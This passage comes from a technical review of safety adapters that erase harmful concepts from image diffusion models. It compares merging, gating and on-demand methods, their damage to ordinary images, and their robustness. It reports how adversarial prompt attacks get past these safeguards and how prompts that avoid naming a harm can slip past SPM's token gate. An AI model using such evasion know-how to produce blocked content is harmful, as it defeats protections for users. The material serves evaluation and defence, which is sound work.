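With Task Vectors, the model's CLIP score was 4.80, which means that the images no longer had anything to do with their prompts, as one would expect if seven similar corrections were added together. Scaling the sum down would have brought it closer to an average, so the failure was probably due as much to the chosen scale as to the method.

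Co-Merge was the safest method, but Liu and colleagues overstate its advantage when they write that it consistently outperforms the others. Plain averaging removed nearly three quarters of the unsafe images and left ordinary pictures almost untouched. Co-Merge left half as many unsafe images as averaging did, but worsened each quality measure by about one point. It was only two points safer than TIES, a gap close to the detectors' false-alarm rate, but TIES did much more damage to ordinary pictures.

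The number of prompts hardly affects safety. The unsafe-image rate was 7% with 100 prompts and 8% with 10 or 50, and the CLIP score was 32.3 with 100 prompts and 33.3 with 10 or 50. An operator might reasonably prefer 50 prompts, since the difference in the unsafe-image rate is within the noise and the drop in CLIP score at 100 prompts is larger than the usual differences between these settings.

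### Fitting one matrix to many adapters

Before AlignGuard, *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fused separate erasure adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It trains one LoRA for each concept, using eight generated images and a mask for each that marks where the concept appears. Training weakens the attention between the concept's name and the masked area. Before this training, a separate edit removes traces of the concept from the other words in the prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In one example, the model could draw a puppy using only the marker at the end of the prompt.

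To combine the adapters, Lu and colleagues look for a single matrix W* that reproduces each adapter's output on the text it was meant for. They minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W* eᵢⱼ − (W′ + BᵢAᵢ) eᵢⱼ‖² + λ Σₚ ‖W* eₚ − W eₚ‖²

where the eᵢⱼ are embeddings of words from prompts about concept i, the eₚ come from ordinary captions, W is the original matrix and W′ the matrix after the first edit. The first part makes W* act like the violence adapter on text about violence and like the self-harm adapter on text about self-harm. The second part keeps ordinary text as it was. This is a least-squares problem, so linear algebra solves it in one step.

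The method works best when the concepts use different words. If the violence adapter turns the embedding of "blood" into 1 and the self-harm adapter turns it into 3, the best W* gives 2, which matches neither. Still, Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way and found that a weighted sum of the same adapters erased less.

Liu and colleagues point out that MACE is also limited by its masks, which restrict it to concepts with a definite place in the picture, such as a knife. Harassment is harder to mask because it often lies in how people in the picture relate to each other.

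Newer models raise a further difficulty because they can draw several unwanted things in one picture. Ko, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mosaic*, tested this on FLUX.1-dev with prompts that each named two cartoon characters. Averaging LoRAs from an earlier method, EraseAnything, removed the characters only 4% of the time, compared with 29% for a version of MACE adapted to FLUX and 55% for their own method. Their method runs the model with each adapter separately and measures where the prediction differs from the base model's. It then uses each adapter's prediction only in the matching area, for example the Mario adapter's around Mario and the polar bear adapter's around the polar bear. The areas stay separate, so the corrections can't interfere, but the model has to run once for every adapter. This method would suit a picture with a weapon on one side and a nude on the other better than one where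 a single figure is both nude and wounded.

*Z-Erase* (2026) returns to adding adapters together, this time in transformers that process text and image in a single stream. It restricts each adapter's training to a limited set of directions and argues that the adapters' updates then stay nearly perpendicular to one another. That assumption is harder to justify for related harms, such as violence and self-harm, than for unrelated objects.

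### Gating with SPM

A merged adapter applies the same weights to every prompt, whether it asks for a bowl of fruit or a cut arm. Gating keeps the adapters separate and adjusts the strength of each one to suit the prompt. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version called SPM, built mainly for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

An SPM adapter is the smallest possible LoRA, with rank 1. For a layer with input x, the output is

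y = W x + γ · (v_reg · x) · v_sig

The vector v_sig is a fixed correction. The product v_reg · x is a single number that sets how much of the correction the input x receives, and the gate γ scales the correction for the whole prompt. If v_reg · x is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the layer adds 0.4 times v_sig. With several adapters, the model adds up their corrections, each with its own γ. In a test that erased Mickey Mouse, ranks of 2, 4 and 8 did no better than rank 1, but this may not hold for a harm category, which is far more varied than one character.

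The gate compares the prompt p with the concept's name c in two ways and uses the larger result:

γ = max(cosine similarity of c and p, share of c's tokens that appear in p)

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the text encoder works with. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a long prompt about a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh". The prompt's CLIP similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but it contains every token in the name, so the adapter runs at full strength.

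To protect other concepts, each adapter also learns to leave the model's predictions unchanged for randomly sampled text embeddings, most of them far from its target. The table shows the effect of adding the gate to such an adapter after it had learned to erase Mickey. FID here compares pictures of other subjects before and after erasure.

| Version | Pictures CLIP no longer matched to Mickey | FID, Snoopy | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
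|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 35.1% | 50.3 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| With gate | 13.5% | 31.3 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The gate greatly reduced changes to unrelated pictures, but by this measure it also weakened the erasure. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient with or without the gate, because the character is gone from their sample pictures and much of the difference is in the background.

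The model still preserved unrelated content as more adapters were added. With Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob erased, the FID on COCO captions was 13.26, compared with 13.24 for the original model. Pictures of Pikachu, which was not an erasure target, changed by an FID of 33, compared with 137 for ESD.

### Harmful prompts that don't name the harm

SPM's gate works better for Snoopy than for self-harm, because people who want Snoopy usually write "Snoopy". A prompt for a girl on a bathroom floor with a razor and red water contains no token of "self-harm", so the gate relies on the cosine similarity. If that is 0.25, the self-harm adapter runs at a quarter of its strength on a prompt it was meant to handle.

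The gate can also open for the wrong prompt. If the encoder splits "self-harm" into "self", "-" and "harm", a request for a self-portrait contains two of the three tokens, which sets the gate to at least 0.67. A request for a self-harm helpline poster contains all three, so it would get the full correction.

In SPM's own nudity test, which used I2P's often innocent-sounding prompts, Lyu and colleagues set γ to 2 by hand and trained for 15,000 steps instead of 3,000. NudeNet's detections fell by 85%. This shows that a rank-1 adapter can suppress nudity, but it is little evidence of whether the automatic gate would have recognised the prompts. When they moved the adapter to community versions of Stable Diffusion, the people in one example were clothed at a strength of 2 but not at 1.

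More recent gates use examples of harmful prompts instead of relying on the name alone, as Gong and colleagues do when they measure a prompt's distance from clusters of such prompts. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, calibrate a gate for each concept in video models. They take the highest similarity between any token of the prompt and any token of the concept, and compute

g = σ((similarity − τ)/T)

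The function σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The threshold τ and the width T come from a test set of unsafe and harmless prompts that also includes prompts about the other erased concepts. With τ = 0.6 and T = 0.05, a prompt with a similarity of 0.7 gets a gate value of 0.88, and one with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.12. SPM would give these prompts strengths of at least 0.7 and 0.5.

Each FADE adapter also trains on prompts about the other concepts, where it has to leave the model's prediction unchanged. After FADE erased 16 concepts from the video model Wan2.1, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 4.9% of frames on average, compared with 77.8% for the original model and 15.5% for the best competing method. The 16 concepts were ten objects, five painters' styles and nudity, so most of them have a clear name. Calibration helps the gate distinguish named concepts, but it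 can't detect a harm that the prompt doesn't express.

### Composing adapters on demand with DyME

*DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) distinguishes the erasure scope, which is every concept the operator has prepared to remove, from the erasure subset, which is the concepts that need removing for a given request. A merged adapter treats the two as the same. If an operator has seven category adapters, the scope is all seven categories. The subset is only self-harm for the photograph of a cut arm, and it is empty for a bowl of fruit.

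DyME has one rank-8 LoRA adapter for each concept and switches on only those for the concepts being erased. The model runs once with each active adapter, and DyME averages the resulting noise predictions instead of adding the adapters' weights. Averaging also has a weakness, because the prediction from an adapter that removes a knife is combined with predictions from others that may leave the knife in.

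To reduce interference, DyME trains the adapters together under two constraints. The first acts on training prompts. It measures how far adapter i shifts the output of a cross-attention layer, ΔOᵢ, and gives each pair of adapters a score:

OS(i, j) = 1 − cos(ΔOᵢ, ΔOⱼ)

Two identical shifts score 0, two perpendicular shifts score 1, and two opposite shifts would score 2. Training raises the score, so the formula as printed favors adapters whose shifts oppose each other, and these shifts could cancel out.

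The second constraint acts on the weights and doesn't depend on any prompt. For adapters that change only the value and output matrices of attention, Mᵢ is the total change to the product of those two matrices. Training tries to bring this expression to zero:

MᵢᵀMⱼ + MⱼᵀMᵢ

The printed loss has a minus sign in front of its size, which would reward overlap and is presumably a misprint. A value of zero guarantees perpendicular shifts only when both adapters receive the same image features and attention weights, not for any input, as the paper claims. In deeper layers the features already differ because each adapter has changed the earlier layers, so the constraint usefully encourages perpendicular shifts but doesn't guarantee them.

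Liu, Zhang and Yuan tested DyME on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CIFAR-100, a standard list of 100 kinds of animals and objects. Each prompt named two to five things to remove, and an image counted as a failure if a classifier found any of them. For the right-hand columns, the prompts named the same number of things that the model should still draw, and the classifier had to find them all.

| Method | Failures, 2 concepts | Failures, 5 concepts | Others kept, 2 concepts | Others kept, 5 concepts |
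|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.5% | 100% | 70.5% | 25.5% |
| MACE | 12.0% | 14.5% | 27.5% | 11.5% |
| SPM | 32.5% | 53.0% | 60.5% | 22.0% |
| DyME without constraints | 40.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 25.5% |
| DyME | 2.0% | 6.0% | 70.5% | 25.5% |

The unprotected model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, scores low for five concepts because it is poor at drawing five things at once. DyME gets exactly the same score because it switches off every adapter when a prompt names none of the targets.

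With two concepts, failures rose from 2% to 8.5% without the constraint on weights and to 34.5% without the one on training prompts. The way of combining adapters mattered even more. When the researchers kept both constraints but replaced the averaged predictions with each of two older methods, one that adds the weights and one that alternates between adapters, failures averaged 53% across the two. That average doesn't show which method did worse, but it does show that perpendicular training doesn't make every way of combining adapters safe.

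DyME was also less reliable with large groups. A second benchmark required it to remove all the characters belonging to a brand, up to 62 at once. Its failure rate was 6.5% for brands with few characters and 51% for brands with many.

These tests all used objects and characters, and the researchers deliberately left out sexual and violent prompts. Harm categories are likely to be harder, because DyME's analysis found more interference between adapters for similar concepts, and violence and self-harm overlap considerably. The test prompts also consisted of "a photo of the" followed by the target names, so it was easy to pick the right subset of adapters. In a real service, a classifier would have to recognize that a prompt describing a razor and red water calls for the self-harm adapter.

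### Sharing an adapter among related concepts

Separate adapters for razors, ropes, pill bottles and every other unwanted object would soon become unmanageable. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) group related concepts and train one adapter, called SuPLoRA, for each group. A language model does the grouping, and might put jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird" and many celebrities under "person".

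Grouping concepts makes an adapter more likely to erase more than intended. For example, an adapter that erases 30 celebrities may learn to erase faces in general. To prevent this, SuPLoRA limits what the adapter can respond to. Tu and colleagues collect text embeddings for descriptions of the parent concept, such as "person", and find the main directions among them. They then choose the adapter's matrix A so that its rows are perpendicular to those directions, which keeps the adapter from responding to them. They freeze A and train only B.

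Suppose the embedding of "person" is (1, 0), so that A is (0, 1). Then A · (1, 0) = 0, and the adapter adds nothing, regardless of what B contains. A celebrity's name with the embedding (0.9, 0.4) gives 0.4, so B can still learn to remove that celebrity. In a self-harm adapter, the same design could protect "person" and "arm" while the adapter learns to respond to cutting.

After training the group adapters, Tu and colleagues use MACE's least-squares method to fuse them into one set of weights. They tested the result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts at once.

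| Measure | MACE | SPM | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased celebrities still recognised | 6.3% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Erased objects still recognised | 9.2% | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| NudeNet detections on I2P | 158 | 639 | 121 |
| Other celebrities still recognised | 78.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Other objects still recognised | 50.6% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| FID on COCO | 18.36 | 21.15 | 17.92 |
| Storage | 198 MB | 218 MB | 154 MB |

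SuPLoRA had the best overall balance, though it erased celebrities slightly less well than MACE. SPM did far worse on nudity than in its own paper, possibly because Lyu and colleagues set its strength by hand in that paper. MACE kept other concepts much better here than in DyME's tests, where the share of other objects it could still draw fell from 78% to 15% as the number of erased classes rose from 5 to 20. Both comparisons come from teams with a competing method, so how well MACE scales remains uncertain.

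Grouping mainly saves space. Without it, the adapters took up 28.5 MB instead of 7.1 MB, but the share of erased concepts that the model could still draw was almost the same (6.0% instead of 5.8%). Freezing A did more for image quality. The CLIP score for parent concepts such as "person" was 25.19 with an ordinary LoRA, 26.08 with a random frozen A, and 26.21 with the chosen one. Most of the benefit on that measure came from having fewer weights to train, although the chosen A also did better than the random one on other celebrities and objects.

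Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suppress a group of concepts less when they have little in common. This is a concern for harm categories such as self-harm, whose various kinds look so different that "person" may be the only visual parent they share. Grouping by appearance instead would put stab wounds and self-inflicted cuts together, so the operator could no longer control violence and self-harm separately.

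### Time, storage, reversibility and missed categories

| Design | Extra time per image | What the operator stores | Removing one category later | If a harmful prompt isn't recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (Co-Merge) | None | One adapter, or only the changed model | Merge the remaining adapters again | No effect, because the adapter is always on |
| Gating (SPM) | About 0.15 seconds per adapter | One small adapter per concept | Delete one adapter | The adapter runs at low strength |
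| On demand (DyME) | One more run of the model for each active adapter after the first | One rank-8 adapter per concept | Delete one adapter | The adapter stays off |
| Grouping (SuPLoRA) | None after fusion | One set of changed weights | Train its group again if it shares one, then fuse again | No effect, because the weights are always changed |

Lyu and colleagues measured about three seconds per image on an A100 card without SPM, so seven adapters would add roughly a third to that time. DyME adds no time for a harmless prompt or a prompt with one harm, but a prompt with three harms takes about three times as long.

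Storage is a minor issue for an operator blocking a few harm categories. SPM's adapters take up 218 MB for 64 concepts, or about 3.4 MB each, so seven would need about 24 MB. Storage matters more for an operator with thousands of characters to block.

An operator that keeps the separate adapters can undo a merge or change which categories it includes, although Co-Merge then has to run its test prompts again. Removing one category is much harder for someone who has only the merged weights.

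Failing to recognise a prompt's harm category can affect safety more than the choice of adapter. On CoProV2's self-harm prompts, 59% of images from the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5 were unsafe. If an on-demand system recognised 90% of these prompts and its adapter worked perfectly, 5.9% of the images would still be unsafe. Co-Merge left 7% unsafe without needing to recognise the category. An on-demand system that recognised fewer than about 88% of the prompts would do worse than Co-Merge, even with a perfect adapter.

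A gate that picks the wrong harm category does less damage than one that treats the prompt as harmless. Each of AlignGuard's seven adapters alone removed more than half of the unsafe self-harm images, so a gate that confuses self-harm with violence still provides much of the protection. Li and colleagues guard against harmful prompts that the gate misses by permanently building a weaker edit for all concepts into the model and adding the gated adapters to it. In their tests, that edit alone left most of the content it was meant to erase visible, so it would be a poor substitute for an adapter that failed to switch on.

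## Measuring the damage to ordinary images

Filters and adapters cause different problems for people who ask for harmless pictures. A filter refuses some harmless requests but leaves the pictures it allows unchanged, while an ungated adapter can alter every picture without refusing any request. Someone who asks for two nurses beside a blue chair may get an error from a filter, or one nurse beside a grey chair from an adapter. Errors are easy to count, but noticing a missing nurse requires comparing the picture with the request.

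An operator can measure the damage from either a filter or an adapter as the share of harmless requests that fail, so a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of them counts the same as an adapter that spoils the images for 2%. Most papers on adapters instead report FID and CLIP score, which can't be converted into a number of failures.

### AlignGuard's image quality

Liu and colleagues measured AlignGuard's effect on pictures generated from 3,000 COCO captions.

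| Base model | FID before | FID after | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 33.5 | 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| SDXL | 68.9 | 75.2 | 35.6 | 34.7 |

They conclude that the adapter doesn't harm the model's ability to generate images from safe prompts. The scores for the two older models roughly support this, but SDXL's FID rose by 9%. The change of 1.2 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is too small to interpret. With a rank-2 adapter, FID fell to 68.7, slightly better than with no adapter, even though safety training is unlikely to make ordinary images more realistic. At rank 16, FID was 77.7, a much clearer sign of damage.

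FID also doesn't measure whether the pictures match their prompts. If someone shuffled all 3,000 pictures so that each caption had the wrong one, the FID would stay the same.

FID can improve even when a safety method makes the pictures worse. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues generated pictures from I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three random seeds per prompt. SLD's maximum setting reduced FID from 46.5 to 38.3 (lower is better), but the pictures formed three distinct clusters, the same number as the seeds. With SLD at that setting, the starting noise apparently influenced the pictures more than the prompt did. Safe-CLIP weakened artistic styles and made pictures more like photographs, which also lowers FID when the reference set consists of photographs.

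### Checking each detail of a request

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that standard scores have made recent safety methods look almost free of side effects. They retested these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA, which turns each prompt into questions about the picture. For "two nurses beside a blue chair", the questions might be how many nurses there are and what colour the chair is. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. The model generates one picture per prompt, a vision-language model answers the questions, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

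They also used GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts about objects, counts and colours. The unsafe-image rate in the table is an average over five sets of sexual prompts, four of which were designed to get past safety protections.

| Method | TIFA | GenEval | CLIP score | FID | Unsafe-image rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1% |
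| SLD, medium setting | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 38.1% |
| SAGE (their method) | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |

DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones, is the best example of a method that scores well despite damaging ordinary images. Its FID is better than the unprotected model's, yet it gets more details wrong. The damage also varied by subject, with DES losing 13 points on questions about food and only about one on spatial relations, while its CLIP score was close to 30 in every category.

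The objections to CLIP score are weaker than those to FID. In this table, CLIP score ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES. Its scale is compressed, though, so a one-point loss that looks trivial can accompany a loss of two to five points on TIFA. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, AlignGuard lowered CLIP score by 0.9 in the test by Liu and colleagues, and lowered TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9 in the test by Yousaf and colleagues. The TIFA score for questions about activities fell the most, from 72.3 to 66.9, while the score for counting improved slightly.

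### Semantic collapse and a proposed remedy

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. They measure how widely the embeddings z of harmless prompts spread around their average z̄:

S = average of ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Suppose two prompts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and S, the mean squared distance from that average, is 0.5. If safety training moves the embeddings to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), S falls to 0.23, and the image network has a smaller difference between them to use when generating two different images.

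They also check whether each prompt keeps its nearest neighbours. If four of a prompt's five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 4/6, because the old and new lists together contain six different prompts. They use the term semantic collapse for shrinking spread combined with changing neighbours. With DES, the spread fell to 80% of its original value overall and to 68% for food prompts. Across TIFA's categories, the loss in score correlated strongly with both the fall in spread (r = −0.86) and the loss of neighbours (r = −0.90).

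There are only eleven categories, and food could account for much of the correlation. Semantic collapse also can't explain everything, since MACE lost almost 14 points on TIFA without changing the text encoder. The stronger evidence comes from the remedy, SAGE, which adds two terms to the training of DES. The first penalises any loss of spread:

L_spread = max(0, S_original − S_adapted)

The second term trains the encoder to preserve the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Preserving this pattern exactly could bring back sexual content, so training first shifts the new embeddings in the direction of "nudity". In a smaller test, 4.3% of images were unsafe without that shift, compared with 1.1% with it.

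| Training | TIFA | Unsafe-image rate |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| With the spread term | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| With the neighbour term | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| With both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Since each term recovers most of the lost score, the shape of the embedding space probably matters. But SAGE also has side effects. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, it scored 53.0, against 56.1 for the unprotected model and 44.5 for DES. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lost 3.4 points on TIFA, about the same as AlignGuard, though SAGE blocked far more sexual content.

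The main results also cover only nudity. When Yousaf and colleagues extended SAGE to violence and other harms on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its CLIP score was 24.9, compared with 26.3 for the nudity version. They report no TIFA score for the broader version, but in their main table, CLIP scores near 25 accompany TIFA losses of roughly five points or more. SAGE works only on methods that retrain the text encoder, so it doesn't help most safety adapters.

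### Counting, colour and position after erasure

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, tested 17 methods and variants for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured removal on 200 sexual I2P prompts, and damage to harmless pictures with GenEval and T2I-CompBench++. The latter tests whether a model gives each object its own colour, shape or texture and puts it in the right place. Given one of their example prompts, for a green banana and a brown dog, a damaged model may swap the colours or leave out the banana.

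The table gives the change from the unprotected model's score. The two-object results come from GenEval, and the other results on harmless prompts come from T2I-CompBench++.

| Method | Nudity removed | Colour | Texture | Position | Counting | Two objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (score) | 0% | 0.357 | 0.397 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.351 | 17.9 |
| FMN | 32% | −15% | −6% | −3% | −2% | −22% | 17.7 |
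| SPM | 59% | −3% | −6% | +7% | 0% | −8% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −2% | +6% | −22% | −4% | −24% | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −2% | +9% | −31% | +1% | −2% | 18.3 |
| Receler | 95% | −19% | −14% | −23% | −4% | −27% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | −27% | −14% | −26% | −10% | −32% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −26% | −16% | −53% | −20% | −31% | 18.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −52% | −46% | −56% | −50% | −43% | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | −66% | −70% | −76% | −51% | −90% | 23.0 |
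| EraseDiff | 100% | −97% | −97% | −100% | −90% | −99% | 73.1 |

FID revealed only the worst failures, such as EraseDiff. AdvUnlearn lost about half its ability to match colours and count, but its FID rose by only 0.6. AdvUnlearn also often omitted the first object when a prompt named several, and SalUn repeatedly produced the same plain backgrounds, such as brick walls.

The position results look dramatic partly because the unprotected model was already poor at placing objects. It scored only 0.117, so UCE's 22% fall amounts to 0.025.

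Strong erasure damages composition with many of the methods but not all, although Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. ACE removed 99.5% of the nudity with no change in its average T2I-CompBench++ score, and a variant of ResAlign removed all of it while its score fell 2.8%. Steering can also damage composition. SAFREE changes no weights, but its average score fell 7.8%.

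The exact figures depend on the set-up. Both 2026 studies applied MACE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the result on GenEval, but the colour score was 36% in one and 55% in the other. An operator should therefore test its own adapter rather than rely on a published score.

There is much less evidence on newer models. Zheng and colleagues tested harmless prompts on Z-Image with GenEval and several other benchmarks. They found that an ESD-style method could beat the other methods on safety only by severely damaging ordinary pictures.

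### Swimwear, surgery and other neighbours

An adapter is most likely to damage harmless pictures that resemble forbidden ones. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) explain in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that many erasure methods remove the whole direction associated with a concept, including visual features the concept shares with harmless ones.

Suppose bloodshed has the direction (0.8, 0.6), where the second number stands for exposed tissue, and surgery is (0, 1). Removing the bloodshed direction changes surgery to (0, 1) − 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.48, 0.64). Upman and colleagues instead compute a direction that accounts for a few concepts the model should keep. If that direction avoided surgery completely, the method would remove only (1, 0) and leave surgery unchanged. But bloodshed would keep its second component, so fully protecting surgery could leave some gore behind.

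Erasing one concept can also damage images of related ones. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased "cat" from Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to identify what the model drew for other prompts. After erasure with Receler, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 84% to 15% for panthers. It stayed at 100% for houses and hot-air balloons, so a test using only those prompts would have missed the damage.

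The damage may spread further. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in different sizes, colours and materials. The share of non-target objects that the models drew correctly fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for objects closest to the erased one. Some colours also moved to the wrong object. With "couch" erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

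Image quality can fall even when objects remain recognisable. In tests by Amara and colleagues, UCE kept visually similar objects almost as recognisable as before (82.7%, compared with 85.0%). But after UCE had erased "cat", pictures of related animals scored 72 instead of 88 on a model trained to detect visible flaws, about the same as for the other methods. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures generally preferred those from the original model.

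For harm categories, the best evidence comes from harmful prompts rewritten to be neutral. Komaei Koma and colleagues changed "a naked man" to "a man", for example, and checked how well the pictures matched the new prompts. The score fell by 2% for UCE, 9% for ESD, 15% for ACE, 37% for MACE and 65% for AdvUnlearn. ACE's result is especially useful because it shows that removing nudity made the model worse at drawing people in the scenes where nudity used to appear, even though its average score on general composition hadn't changed.

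There is little direct evidence on images of swimwear, medicine and art. Amara and colleagues paired "bikini" with gymnastics clothing, "blood" with veins, "fight" with boxing and "nudity" with the Venus de Milo. But they report only averages over groups of such pairs, in a score that combines successful erasure with preservation, so their results don't show whether images of the Venus de Milo were preserved. Vice and colleagues used harmless phrases such as "scars of wisdom" for self-harm and "slashing prices" for violence. These phrases test whether a model overreacts to words, but few of them describe an image that would look like the forbidden one.

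Adding neighbouring concepts to the training data helps preserve them, but it can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues used an erasure method to remove cats while preserving tigers and panthers, pictures of tigers and panthers improved, but cats gradually reappeared. A developer who adds prompts about surgery and shaving to a self-harm adapter's safe prompts should therefore measure the unsafe-image rate again.

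### A test set and a rule for rejection

A practical test needs at least four groups of harmless prompts. These would suit adapters for self-harm, sexual content and violence:

| Group | Examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed requests | Three green cups to the left of a white dog | Objects, counts, colours, positions |
| Long requests | A street market described in 60 words | Every detail in the description |
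| Neutral twins | A person sitting on a bathroom floor | The person, the pose and the setting |
| Harmless neighbours | Stitching a wound, shaving, swimwear, a classical nude, boxing | Missing blades or limbs, added clothes, changed style |

GenEval and TIFA can supply the detailed requests. The Six-CD benchmark has neutral twins, which *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) uses to test nudity removal. Most benchmarks barely test neighbours, as *Beyond Text Prompts* points out, so these usually need new prompts. One way to write them, from *InGuard* (2026), is to have a vision-language model describe real photographs. An operator could do this with pictures from nursing manuals, swimwear catalogues and museums.

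The tester generates each picture with and without the adapter, using the same seed, and a vision-language judge marks whether every requested detail is present. Let n be the number of prompts in a group, b the number that only the base model draws correctly, and c the number that only the adapted model draws correctly. The loss and its 95% interval are

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

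A reasonable rule is to reject the adapter if the upper end of this interval exceeds five percentage points in any group. With 1,000 prompts, b = 60 and c = 40, the loss is 2 points and the interval runs from about 0 to 4, so the adapter passes. With 300 prompts and the same rates, the interval runs from about −1.6 to 5.6, so the operator needs more prompts before accepting the adapter. The five-point limit is a judgement, and a medical publisher might allow only one or two points for surgery. The operator should set the limit before seeing the results and apply it to each group separately, because the loss can vary between groups. AlignGuard lost an average of 3.2 points on TIFA, but 5.4 on activities.

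People should also compare 100 pairs of pictures without knowing which model made each one, because an automated judge that checks details can overlook a distorted hand. If they prefer the base model's picture in 61 or more pairs, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and the operator should reject the adapter even if it passed every other test.

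## Testing whether the protection lasts

A safety adapter can do well on a benchmark and still fail in use. It needs separate tests for what happens when people word their requests unusually, generate the same picture many times, train the model further, or run the model without its safety parts.

### Unusual and hostile prompts

A hostile prompt is text that someone has tuned, usually with software, until it produces forbidden content without openly asking for it. Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard, their merged safety adapter, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against four published attacks, each starting from CoProV2's test prompts. The table shows unsafe-image rates, with the original prompts in the first row for comparison.

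| Prompts | No protection | ESD | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoProV2 prompts | 51% | 22% | 7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 67% | 43% | 12% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57% | 21% | 9% |
| P4D | 48% | 23% | 7% |

AlignGuard lost little of its protection under attack. But two of the attacks produced fewer unsafe images from the unprotected model than the original prompts did, so this wasn't a very hard test.

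A method's results on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to its results on hostile ones. Zheng and colleagues report a harder test for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using attack prompts that produced unsafe images 58% to 83% of the time without protection. SPM, the rank-1 adapter, left 12.6% of images unsafe on I2P's sexual prompts but 67.4% on MMA-Diffusion's attack prompts. On I2P, UCE left 8.2% unsafe and MACE 7.1%, but on P4D's attack prompts UCE left 43.7% and MACE 8.0%.

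Protection can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. Zheng and colleagues trained Z-Image to draw a dog when the prompt asked for a cat. They then tested it on prompts with different vocabulary and sentence structure, half of them in Chinese. With an ESD-style method, a cat still appeared in 14% of images when the prompts resembled the training prompts and in 52% when they didn't. A service that accepts several languages should test its adapter in each of them.

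### The same prompt with another seed

The seed is the number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* examines how much the seed matters after a method has removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It ran each of 200 sexual prompts with one fixed seed and then with 20 others. The last column gives the share of images from the other 20 seeds that contained nudity, counting only prompts that produced none with the fixed seed.

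| Method | Unsafe, 1 seed | Unsafe, 20 seeds | Nudity after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |

A fixed-seed test can mislead about individual prompts, because one safe picture doesn't show that the prompt is safe. If every attempt had a 7% chance of producing nudity, ten attempts would produce at least one nude picture 52% of the time. The real figure would be lower if a few prompts produced most of the nudity. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* calls the result of a fixed-seed test a "safety illusion". The term fits individual prompts but is too strong for the overall rate, which hardly differs between the first two columns.

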